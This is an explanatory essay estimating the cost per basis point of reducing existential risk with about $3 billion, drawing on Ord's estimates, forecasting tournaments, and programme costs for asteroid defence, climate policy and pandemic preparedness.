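# The cost-effectiveness of spending a few billion dollars on existential risk reduction

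## Existential risk, basis points, and the size of the budget

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period, most often a century. Governments, foundations and private donors can spend money to lower this risk, for example on vaccines against new pathogens, asteroid surveys, arms control or research into the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). They could instead spend it on malaria nets or roads. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out when spending on existential risk is worth its cost. A budget of $3 billion is a convenient test case because it is large for a foundation but small for a state.

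The calculations are short, but their inputs are disputed, especially the probability. Informed people's estimates of it differ by a factor of more than ten for some threats and by a factor of several hundred for at least one.

### Existential and global catastrophes

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and the author of *The Precipice* (2020), counts three ways for humanity to lose its potential: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. A war that killed seven billion people would not be an existential catastrophe under this definition if the survivors' descendants rebuilt over ten thousand years. A permanent worldwide tyranny might be one, even if it killed no one.

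"Global catastrophe" is the usual term for an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. The threshold varies. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set it at 5 billion deaths. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, set it at a tenth of humanity within five years, which today means about 800 million people. In a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on the subject, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked about pandemics that kill at least 1 billion. An estimate such as a "10% chance of catastrophe" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the speaker is using.

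### From probabilities to dollars

The basic calculation is:

expected benefit per dollar = (absolute reduction in probability × value of avoiding the event) / cost

Because the reductions are small, people in the field measure them in basis points. One basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the cost per basis point is the dollars needed to lower a risk by that much. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, one basis point of extinction risk equals 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 expected deaths. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, since lowering the risk by one basis point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody and otherwise makes no difference to whether humanity survives. If $3 billion lowered the risk by exactly one basis point, the cost would be $3,750 per expected death prevented.

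The formula needs the absolute reduction in risk, but people often quote the relative one. If a programme cuts a 2% risk by 1% in relative terms, the risk falls to 1.98%, an absolute reduction of 0.02 percentage points, or two basis points. Someone who took "a 1% reduction" to mean a full percentage point would credit the programme with 100 basis points, 50 times the actual reduction.

The reduction in risk can be negative, since a project meant to lower a risk may raise it (a backfire). Dividing total benefit by total cost gives the average return, but a donor deciding whether to add money needs the marginal return, which is what the next dollar achieves. The value depends on what one counts. A government can multiply expected deaths by its value of a statistical life, the sum it treats as worth spending to prevent one expected death. A health economist may prefer to count years of life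 saved (life-years), and may discount later ones at a yearly rate. Someone who counts future generations has to ask how long humanity would last given the background risk, which is the risk from every source the programme doesn't address, and whether the present is a "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by very low risk if humanity survives it.

The choice between the existential and the global measure can decide whether a programme looks like a bargain. Nuclear war is the clearest case. Ord puts the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, which is fifty times higher. Shulman and Thornley assume that such a war would kill at least 5 billion people, most of them through famine, because smoke from burning cities would chill the planet and ruin harvests for years. (Some scientists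 doubt that the cooling would be so severe. Shulman also thinks it less likely than many estimates imply, though he and Thornley still expect deaths in the billions.)

If $3 billion of diplomacy and inspections cut both probabilities by a relative 1%, existential risk would fall by a tenth of a basis point, at a cost of $30 billion per basis point. The risk of global catastrophe would fall by five basis points, at $600 million per basis point. With 5 billion lives at stake, that would prevent 2.5 million expected deaths at $1,200 each. The programme is therefore an expensive way to reduce existential risk but a cheap way to save lives. By contrast, a refuge that a small group could use to rebuild civilisation after a disaster would save hardly anyone now living, but it might do a good deal to keep a global catastrophe from becoming an existential one.

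### Ord's estimates, threat by threat

Ord's table in *The Precipice*, the usual starting point, gives his odds that each threat causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years. The last column below divides $3 billion by the whole of each risk, in basis points. This is the lowest cost per basis point that a budget of that size could reach, because it assumes the money eliminates the threat entirely.

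| Threat | Ord's odds over 100 years | Basis points | Cost per basis point if $3 billion removed all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | $3 million |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 333 | $9 million |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $300 million |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $300 million |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $3 billion |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $3 billion |
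| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | $300 billion |
| All threats together | 1 in 6 | 1,667 | $1.8 million |

The total also includes 1 in 1,000 for other environmental damage, 1 in 50 for a mixed group of human-made threats such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia, and 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made threats.

Ord told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that these numbers are his own subjective estimates. He does not claim that the evidence compels others to accept them. He said he published them because a reader who learns only that a risk is "serious" cannot tell whether he means one in a million or something far higher.

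The estimates for natural threats have the strongest evidence behind them. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction were 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be roughly 2 in a billion, so the true natural risk must be much lower. Ord infers from this record that it is below about 1 in 2,000 per century. Astronomers know of four asteroids more than 10 kilometres across on orbits near the Earth's, and believe they have found them all, along with about 95% of the 920 or so that measure between 1 and 10 kilometres. In an average century, the chance that one of the largest hits the Earth is about 1 in 1.5 million. None of the four is on course to hit in the next hundred years, so Ord puts the chance for this century at least a hundred times lower. Most of his 1 in 1,000,000 estimate for asteroids and comets must therefore come from smaller asteroids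 and from comets, which are harder to detect and deflect.

Nothing comparable exists for the human-made threats. Ord gets his 10% for AI by multiplying two judgements, a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at about 300 times the risk from natural ones, because evolution does not select pathogens for killing their hosts, whereas a weapons programme or a cult might design one to do so. This is a good reason to think the engineered risk is higher, but not a reason to choose 300 times over 30 times.

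Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, written by a researcher who worked with the group Convergence Analysis, finds even that margin surprisingly narrow and notes that Ord never says which AI disasters his 10% covers. That figure might include only systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner. A funder who backs work on one of these problems therefore cannot tell how much of the 1,000 basis points that problem accounts for.

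Ord expects the world to recognize these threats and do more about them, and his estimate of 1 in 6 already allows for that response. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the risk at about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them. Because the 1 in 6 estimate is based on a good deal of future spending, a new $3 billion would reduce the risk below that level only if it added to the spending he already expected.

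In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed the main threats four years after the book came out. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen, for two reasons. Emissions were running well below the worst scenario, in part because people had acted to cut them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that the worst cases had been less likely all along. Cost-effectiveness estimates should keep these reasons separate, because spending can be credited with the first kind of reduction, while research that produces the second kind is valuable only if it improves later decisions.

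Ord thought nuclear risk had gone up because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian warheads. He saw changes in both directions on AI risk. The race between companies raised it, but the shift to language models, which are not agents by nature, lowered it. That shift is much less reassuring now, because developers routinely run language models as agents.

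### Forecasters and experts

Ord's estimate is one person's judgement, and a pooled judgement might be more reliable. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. From June to October 2022 they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and debated in teams. The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so on the long-run questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say.

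According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with median extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38%. The superforecasters' 0.074% for nuclear extinction was close to Ord's 0.1% for nuclear existential catastrophe, but they gave 0.01% for engineered pathogens where Ord gives 3.3%. The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe explains part of that last gap, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 300.

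*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the superforecasters or the experts, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Their track record has not settled the disagreement so far either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more: on four benchmarks they had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, against the experts' 24.6%. This is some reason to discount the superforecasters' lower concern about AI. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' short-run accuracy showed no correlation with their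 views of the long-run risks.

The medians also deserve caution for two reasons. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The expert median may therefore partly reflect who agreed to take part. And in the researchers' survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds instead of percentages and changed the accompanying examples. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less suggestible, which is plausible, but the organisers had not tested this.

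More recent numbers come from Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of a large volunteer crowd. In the 2025 figures that Shulman and Thornley quote, the crowd gives an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070 and a 33% chance that the world's population drops by at least 10% within some five-year period before 2100. If such a drop occurs, the crowd gives a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen causes it, which implies a 7.6% chance of a drop caused by an engineered pathogen. The 33% is well above what either group in the tournament gave for much the same event. The 11% includes wars far smaller than a full-scale exchange, such as one in which two countries each detonate 50 warheads abroad.

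Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent, they get 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about a 17% risk of global catastrophe in a century, and about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They regard the 17% as a minimum, because the pandemic figure leaves out plagues that kill 5 billion people without ending civilisation for good. That is fair, but any error in Ord's odds carries over into the result, and if the superforecasters are right about AI and pathogens, most of the remaining risk would come from nuclear war.

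### What the size of a risk allows

The size of a risk limits how much any budget can reduce it. If the asteroid risk this century is 1 in 1,000,000, a programme that eliminated it would lower existential risk by a hundredth of a basis point. If the catastrophe is extinction, that would prevent 8,000 expected deaths, at $375,000 each for a $3 billion programme. American agencies routinely accept higher costs than that to prevent a death, but a programme that reduced risk by a full basis point for the same money would cost a hundredth as much per death prevented. Nobody knows how to eliminate the whole asteroid risk, either. Ord found that none of the deflection methods under discussion would work on an asteroid big enough to threaten extinction.

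The size of a risk limits how much spending can reduce it in total, but not how cost-effective a project can be. A $300,000 project that removed a tenth of the asteroid risk would cost $300 million per basis point, which matches the best rate $3 billion could achieve against nuclear war on Ord's odds. There can be good small projects for reducing small risks, but they can't usefully absorb billions of dollars.

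For larger risks, it helps to ask what share of a threat $3 billion would have to remove to reduce total risk by one basis point. On Ord's odds, it would have to remove a thousandth of the risk from AI, three thousandths of the risk from engineered pandemics, or a tenth of the existential risk from nuclear war. On the superforecasters' odds of extinction, it would have to remove about a fortieth of the risk from AI, about an eighth of the nuclear risk, or all of the risk from engineered pathogens. A pathogen programme that looked easily worth funding on Ord's figures would therefore have to work perfectly on the superforecasters' figures to gain one basis point.

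### Three billion dollars in proportion

World output in 2025 was about $115 trillion, so $3 billion is less than 0.003% of what the world produces in a year. The United States federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, or $3 billion roughly every four hours. NASA's annual budget, about $25 billion, is eight times as large as $3 billion. Divided among everyone alive, $3 billion comes to 38 cents each. If spending it lowered the risk of extinction by one basis point, each person's chance of dying that way would fall by 1 in 10,000.

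## Estimates built from programme costs: asteroids, climate and pandemics

Cost estimates exist for actual programmes against a few threats, so the only other figures needed to calculate the cost per basis point are the size of the risk and the share of it that the programme removes. The most detailed estimates are for asteroid defence, cuts in greenhouse gases and better health systems. The programme costs are fairly reliable, but the share of risk removed is largely an assumption in all three cases. Halving that share doubles the cost per basis point, just as doubling the programme's cost would.

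### Asteroids

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, made the calculation that later authors build on. He took the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century to be 1 in 1,000,000. He supposed that $20 billion would buy a century of detection and deflection, and that the system would work half the time, so the programme lowers the risk by 1 in 2,000,000. To value survival, he assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for another 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That makes 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, and the rest is short:

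0.0000005 × 1.6 × 10^16 = 8 billion expected life-years

$20 billion / 8 billion = $2.50 per life-year

The programme cost is sometimes misreported. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) gives it as $1 billion, but with Matheny's other inputs that would produce about 12 cents per life-year.

The $2.50 figure is low because the assumed future is long. The programme reduces risk by only 0.005 basis points, so it costs $4 trillion per basis point. If one counts only the 8 billion people now alive, it prevents 4,000 expected deaths at $5 million each. A rich government might pay that much per death prevented by a safety rule, but a donor who could buy malaria nets instead would not.

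*Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, bases another estimate on a 2010 report on planetary defence. That report estimated that tracking 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across and launching a test deflection would cost $250 million a year. AI Impacts assumes an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million, adds it up over 2015–2100, and borrows Matheny's 50% success rate. On these assumptions, the programme would reduce extinction risk by 0.0043 basis points, so a full basis point would cost $58.1 billion a year. Paying that for 86 years would cost about $5 trillion before discounting. Because the two calculations use the same risk and success rate, the similarity of this total to Matheny's $4 trillion is not independent confirmation.

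The $250 million a year is also a poor basis for this estimate. In the 2010 report, that spending was expected to last somewhat under a decade, whereas AI Impacts counts it indefinitely. Ten years of it would come to $2.5 billion, or about $580 billion per basis point. But the money was for finding objects that could devastate a region, and for testing deflection on something small. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft shifted the orbit of an asteroid about 160 metres across. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has roughly 240,000 times the volume, which puts it beyond the deflection methods that Ord reviewed. A 50% success rate is therefore hard to defend for asteroids large enough to pose an existential risk.

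Newberry's working draft *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021) uses much lower values. He gives advance warning a 5% chance of averting the damage, whether by deflection, shelters or anything else, and gives a 10-kilometre impact a 1% chance of causing extinction. He intends both as minimums and presents the 5% as a placeholder. Combined with the 1 in 1.5 million chance of such an impact in an average century, these values imply that the surveys lowered extinction risk by 1 in 3 billion, which is 1,500 times less than Matheny's programme was supposed to achieve. The surveys had cost about $600 million, which works out to $180 trillion per basis point. Newberry still gets $18,000 per life saved, because he counts 10^14 future lives.

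His other estimate does not depend on any view about extinction. An asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across might kill a quarter of humanity, or 1.9 billion people, and the chance of one hitting in a century was about 1 in 5,000 before the surveys began. Assuming the same 5% chance that the surveys avert the damage, they cost $31,600 per life saved, far less than the roughly $9 million at which government programmes commonly value a statistical life. This seems the more robust of his two results.

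The $600 million paid for a near-complete count of large asteroids, which is the basis for Ord's low estimate of the impact risk this century. Newberry, following Ord, puts the remaining chance of a 10-kilometre impact this century at 1 in 150 million, and of a 1–10 kilometre impact at 1 in 120,000. The surveys lowered the estimated risk but did not change the path of any asteroid. Newberry correctly accounts for this in his calculation for past work by counting a benefit only if the search finds a threat and people can act on it.

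He drops that condition in his estimates for future work. Extrapolating from past spending, he assumes that $1.2 billion would pay for finding the remaining asteroids. The remaining 1 in 120,000 chance represents about 16,000 expected deaths, so he gets roughly $75,000 per life and, for extinction, just under $1,800 per life with future lives counted. In both figures, he treats finding the last asteroids as removing the danger. Restoring the 5% raises the $75,000 to $1.5 million, and restoring both the 5% and the 1% chance of extinction raises the $1,800 to about $3.6 million. Even if detection alone removed the whole 1 in 150 million risk, spending $1.2 billion on it would cost $18 trillion per basis point.

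Spending has nonetheless gone up. When Matheny wrote, the United States spent about $4 million a year on asteroid detection. The American Geophysical Union (AGU 2025) describes a congressional proposal that would give NASA $341 million for planetary defence, including $300 million for NEO Surveyor, an asteroid-hunting space telescope. At that rate $3 billion would last about nine years. The telescope may well be worth its cost as protection against 140-metre objects, which hit every 30,000 years or so, but hardly any of that cost should be counted as spending on extinction risk. The larger gap is in tracking comets. Newberry puts their catastrophic risk at about the same level as that from untracked asteroids, and they are harder to find because they spend little of their orbits near the Sun.

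### Climate change

AI Impacts found little research on the extinction risk from climate change, so its estimate combines other people's numbers. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of at least 6°C of warming at 11% if greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and at 1.2% if they stop at 500. Models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviewed in 2014 suggest that stopping at the lower level instead of the higher one costs 1–2% of world output or consumption up to 2100. AI Impacts converts this to $1.2–3.1 trillion a year.

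Warming of 6°C would be a disaster but not extinction. To link the two, AI Impacts uses a rough estimate from the Global Challenges Foundation of a 0.01% chance over 200 years that climate change has an "infinite impact", which is close to extinction but not identical. It then assumes that emission cuts lower this chance in the same proportion as they lower the chance of 6°C. On that assumption, the cuts remove 0.88 of a basis point of risk, at a cost of $1.3 trillion to $3.5 trillion a year per basis point. $3 billion would fund the programme for less than a day.

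The estimate depends far more on the 0.01% risk figure than on the assumption of proportionality, though the latter looks like the weakest step. Even a programme that removed the entire 0.01% would gain only one basis point. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, as Ord estimated in *The Precipice*, the same cuts would remove about nine basis points, and the price per basis point would fall about tenfold.

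AI Impacts itself raises a more basic objection to the figure. Governments cut emissions mainly to avoid the damage from moderate warming, which is far more likely than 6°C. If avoiding floods, heatwaves and lost harvests is already worth the full cost of the cuts, the reduction in extinction risk is free, and it makes no sense to divide the full cost by it. If those benefits covered 95% of the cost, only the remaining 5% would count as spending on extinction risk, or about $65 billion to $175 billion a year per basis point. An estimate of the uncovered share would be much more useful to a funder than the full figure in the trillions, but AI Impacts doesn't have one.

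AI Impacts tries to avoid the problem by considering geoengineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate to cool the planet. People mostly regard it as a last resort, so more of its cost might fairly count as insurance against the worst outcomes. Wagner and Weitzman estimate that it would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. AI Impacts assumes the same risk reduction as for emission cuts, 0.88 basis points, which gives $1.1 billion to $11.4 billion a year per basis point, or very roughly $100 billion to $1 trillion over the 86 years.

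This is the cheapest result in the study and also the least secure. The calculation takes the 0.88 from a different programme and does not subtract the dangers of geoengineering itself, which AI Impacts acknowledges could be serious under poor governance. If geoengineering added even one basis point of new risk, the net reduction would be negative and the cost per basis point would be meaningless.

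AI Impacts wanted a stand-in for the cost of reducing the risk from artificial superintelligence, but its final range, $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year per basis point, is too wide for that. It also notes that the estimates could be wrong in either direction. They cover complete solutions, including the expensive last steps, so they may overstate the marginal cost of work on a neglected threat. They may also understate costs, because cost data exist mostly for measures that somebody already thought worth taking, and those may be unusually cheap.

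### Pandemics: three estimates of the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the most complete calculation of this kind. They define existential risk as human extinction, although parts of their estimates also include a permanent collapse of civilisation. Because there is no historical record of such events, they estimate the probability in three ways.

The survey estimate comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 conference survey. The median participant gave a 0.05% chance that a natural pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 2% chance that an engineered one would. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that these answers were probably highly subjective, and that the organisers did not correct for who chose to respond.

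The laboratory estimate starts from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific's 2015 assessment of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Gryphon estimated that accidents in such research in the United States have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a global pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon judged about as serious. They then multiply by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of the relevant research, which gives a yearly chance of a pandemic of 0.016% to 0.8%. Finally, they assume that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be existential, which gives a yearly existential risk of between 1.6 × 10^-8 and 8 × 10^-7.

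The power-law estimate extrapolates from small attacks to enormous ones. In a power law, events become rarer by a fixed ratio each time the death toll grows tenfold. Earlier research found an exponent of about 0.5 for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, which makes attacks about a third as common with each tenfold step. The share of attacks that kill more than 5 billion people is then (5 billion)^-0.5, or 0.000014. If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that 5 billion deaths lead to extinction, the yearly extinction risk is 1.4 × 10^-6. For war, the exponent is 0.41. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one new war every two years, a 10% chance that biological weapons cause the deaths in a war that kills 5 billion, and the same 10% chance of extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 5 × 10^-7. They present the two results as the ends of a range, though terrorism and war are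 separate dangers whose risks would normally be added.

### Pandemics: the programme and the results

Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider a programme to bring every country's human and animal health services up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie extend the programme to a century, allowing for cheaper maintenance and periodic upgrades, and estimate a total cost of about $250 billion. They assume that it would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20%, but extinction risk by only 1% in relative terms, because anyone designing a pathogen to kill everybody would design it to evade medical countermeasures.

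Their formula for the cost per life-year is C/(N × L × R). C is the cost of the programme, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each event, and R the relative reduction. For L they round Matheny's figure down to 10^16 life-years. The terrorism estimate works out like this:

N = 1.4 × 10^-6 a year × 100 years = 0.00014

N × L × R = 0.00014 × 10^16 × 0.01 = 14 billion expected life-years

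$250 billion / 14 billion = about $18 per life-year

The table gives their results for extinction, with the absolute reduction in risk added.

| Estimate | Risk per century (N) | Reduction, in basis points | Cost per life-year, undiscounted | At a 1% discount rate | At a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemic | 0.02 | 2 | $0.125 | $770 | $1,300 |
| Survey, natural pandemic | 0.0005 | 0.05 | $5 | $30,000 | $52,000 |
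| Power law, terrorism | 0.00014 | 0.014 | $18 | $110,000 | $190,000 |
| Power law, war | 0.00005 | 0.005 | $50 | $310,000 | $500,000 |
| Laboratory, high | 0.00008 | 0.008 | $31 | $190,000 | $330,000 |
| Laboratory, low | 0.0000016 | 0.00016 | $1,600 | $9.7 million | $16 million |

They apply the same formula to smaller attacks, counting 50 life-years per death. A century might bring 100 incidents that each kill up to 10 people. Judged on those alone, the programme costs $25 million to $250 million per life-year saved. For one disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people, it costs $250,000 to $2.5 million per life-year. Even the least favourable extinction estimate, $1,600 per life-year, is more than 100 times cheaper than the lowest of these figures.

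Discounting removes most of the advantage. At 5% a year, an endless stream of 10 billion life-years a year is worth the same as 200 billion life-years today, which is one 50,000th of the 10^16 life-years in the undiscounted calculation. Discounting also reduces the programme's cost, because most of the spending lies in the future, but only to about a fifth. Together these changes raise the cost per life-year about 10,000-fold. Rich countries typically consider health spending reasonable below $100,000 per quality-adjusted life-year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare the results with this threshold, and only the survey estimates fall below it.

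They name a risk threshold of 0.0001 a year, or about 1% a century, for the programme to be cost-effective, but their own figures imply a much lower one. With a 1% effect, the programme meets the $100,000 benchmark if extinction risk from pandemics is above roughly 1.6 basis points a century at a 1% discount rate, or 2.6 at 5%. Ord's estimate of 333 basis points for engineered pandemics is far above both thresholds, while the superforecasters' estimate of one basis point is below them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, some researchers put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe in the next 100 years above 1 in 10,000 and possibly as high as 1 in 100, a range that includes both thresholds.

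The true threshold is probably somewhat higher. The published discounted figures can be reproduced almost exactly by spreading the costs over the century but valuing the lost future as though extinction would strike today. If the danger is also spread evenly over the century, the benefits need further discounting. At a 5% rate, the cost per life-year then rises about fivefold and the threshold rises to about 13 basis points. At a 1% rate, the cost per life-year rises only about 1.6-fold.

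### How much weight the pandemic estimate can bear

No study supports the assumed 1% reduction in extinction risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call it conservative, and it looks modest next to the World Bank's 20%, but it may still be too high. The programme brings weak health systems up to a minimum standard that the strongest already exceed (in 2014, only a third of countries reported that they met the international rules), and a pathogen that killed everyone would have to overwhelm the strongest systems too. The programme could still help by detecting an outbreak earlier, but this might reduce the risk by 1%, by 0.1%, or by almost nothing if the pathogen had a long silent incubation. At 0.1%, every cost in the table would be ten times higher.

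The 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory estimate is a guess, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit is "somewhat arbitrary". They think it is, if anything, far too low, because it has to cover scientists who cause harm on purpose and pandemics that permanently end civilisation. The philosopher David Thorstad is unpersuaded, and points out in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023) that the Gryphon report models at most 80 million deaths and never mentions an existential risk. Other researchers have suggested that a modified virus could kill up to a billion people, but that is also far short of extinction. The range of $31 to $1,600 reflects only Gryphon's uncertainty about how often pandemics start. If the 1 in 10,000 guess is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the cost is wrong by the same factor, and the range does not account for this. The estimate also covers only one source of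 danger and leaves out state weapons programmes.

The terrorism estimate extrapolates a power law from attacks that kill a few people to one that kills 5 billion, so it is sensitive to the exponent. An exponent of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would make the estimate about nine times lower. Large events may also be rarer than the power law predicts. A commenter on *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* reported that a truncated power law, which falls faster for the largest events, seemed to fit a dataset of past pandemics well and gave much lower odds of extreme ones. The dataset covers disease outbreaks, but the same concern applies to attacks.

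Another problem is that the terrorism calculation assumes one attack a year and treats each as killing at least one person. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves report that, of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. If the extrapolation should begin from deadly attacks, the risk is about 40 times lower, and the undiscounted cost rises from $18 to around $750 per life-year.

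They reply to such doubts that uncertainty isn't reassuring. When an estimate is very low, uncertainty mostly means the true risk could be higher, and historical data don't reflect technology that doesn't exist yet. The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Anyone who gives the survey's 2% a one-in-ten chance of being right must accept a risk of at least 0.2%, more than ten times the highest power-law figure. But nearly all of that risk then comes from the survey, the estimate for which they make the weakest claims.

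The table charges the full $250 billion to reducing extinction risk, and the rows for small attacks charge it all to preventing a few poisonings and anthrax letters. No government would build a worldwide health system just to prevent small attacks, so "100 times cheaper" is a comparison with a programme nobody would fund. The World Bank priced the programme as a defence against ordinary pandemics, and the results leave out that benefit. If a century brings one pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu, with 50 million deaths, and the programme prevents 20% of them, it saves 10 million lives at $25,000 each, or $500 per life-year on the same assumption of 50 years per death. On those terms the programme is worth its cost even without counting extinction, and any reduction in extinction risk is an added benefit at no extra cost.

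A donor with $3 billion could pay for about 14 months of the health programme. Spending aimed specifically at extinction risk might do better, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention options such as diagnostics that can detect an unknown pathogen and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. When they wrote, the convention had a staff of three and a budget under $1 million a year, while the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had about $77 million. An equivalent body for biological weapons with the same budget would cost $7.7 billion over a century. It would need to remove only 0.03% of the extinction risk from pandemics to match the health programme's risk reduction per dollar.

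## Judgement-based estimates of the cost per basis point

The World Bank could estimate the cost of a health system because countries have built health systems before. There is no tested programme for making advanced AI safe, or for reducing existential risk as a whole. The dollar figures for both come from people who fund or study the work and have tried to judge what it achieves. Many of those figures trace back to one online discussion in 2021.

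Some estimates are prices (what it costs to lower risk by a basis point) and others are values (what lowering it by a basis point would be worth). People often confuse the two. The forecaster Nuño Sempere explains the difference in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, written for the charity evaluator SoGive a few years before he posted it publicly. He once estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be silly. Sempere suspects that the same confusion has inflated valuations of existential risk projects.

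### The 2021 forum answers

In November 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much they would pay to avert a 0.01% chance (one basis point) of existential catastrophe, because he wanted a cut-off that grantmakers could use. He himself would fund a project at $100 million per basis point if more scrutiny was unlikely to change the estimate of its effect much. At $300 million he leaned towards funding if the grant couldn't wait. At $1 billion he leaned weakly against funding for the moment, but he would pay for research and early work, partly because governments or new donors might later take over the project. Well above $10 billion he would not fund it and usually would not study it in depth.

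Zhang's first figure, $100 million, mostly reflects what a small group had become willing to fund. He worked backwards from an intervention, which he declined to name, that people had recently gone from rejecting to supporting without learning anything important about it. He then adjusted for his suspicion that he was too fond of the intervention, and so that reducing risk probably cost more than he thought. He also adjusted for the additional money he expected to arrive, which would let funders pay more.

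Grantmakers' own estimates were no more certain. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that works mainly on AI risk, gave a "very rough gut estimate" of $1 billion, and probably more at the margin. He thought existing grants did better than this but saw little hope of expanding them much at the same quality. Zach Stein-Perlman first said $50 million, for well-directed money, but lowered this to $25 million after deciding that he wouldn't take $100 million away from organisations in the field in exchange for one basis point.

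Simon Skade estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within 100 years if the effective altruism movement lost different amounts of an assumed $50 billion. He put the risk at 10% if it lost nothing, 10.13% if it lost $2 billion and 17% if it lost everything. The least useful $2 billion therefore buys 13 basis points of risk reduction at $154 million each, whereas the whole $50 billion buys 700 at an average of $71 million. All these numbers are guesses, but an advantage of his method is that it estimates the effect of marginal money directly.

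William Kiely based his estimate on a comparison by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who had said he expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. Kiely assumed that a good health charity could save a child's life for $4,250, so preventing the 800,000 expected deaths in a basis point of extinction risk through such charities would cost $3.4 billion. Dividing by 10 and by 100 gives $340 million and $34 million per basis point. Kiely himself called this method wrong because it assumes the answer. The ratio of 10 to 100 is Todd's expectation, and the rest is arithmetic. If Todd was also counting future generations, the true cost would be higher, since saving people now alive would account for only part of the advantage.

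Two other answers estimated the value of reducing risk by a basis point rather than the cost. One commenter multiplied 7 billion people by 0.01% and by $5,000 per life, and got $3.5 billion. Sempere added people who would live later, discounted at 5% a year, and got $70 billion. Either figure could be right even if the best available projects cost $50 million per basis point.

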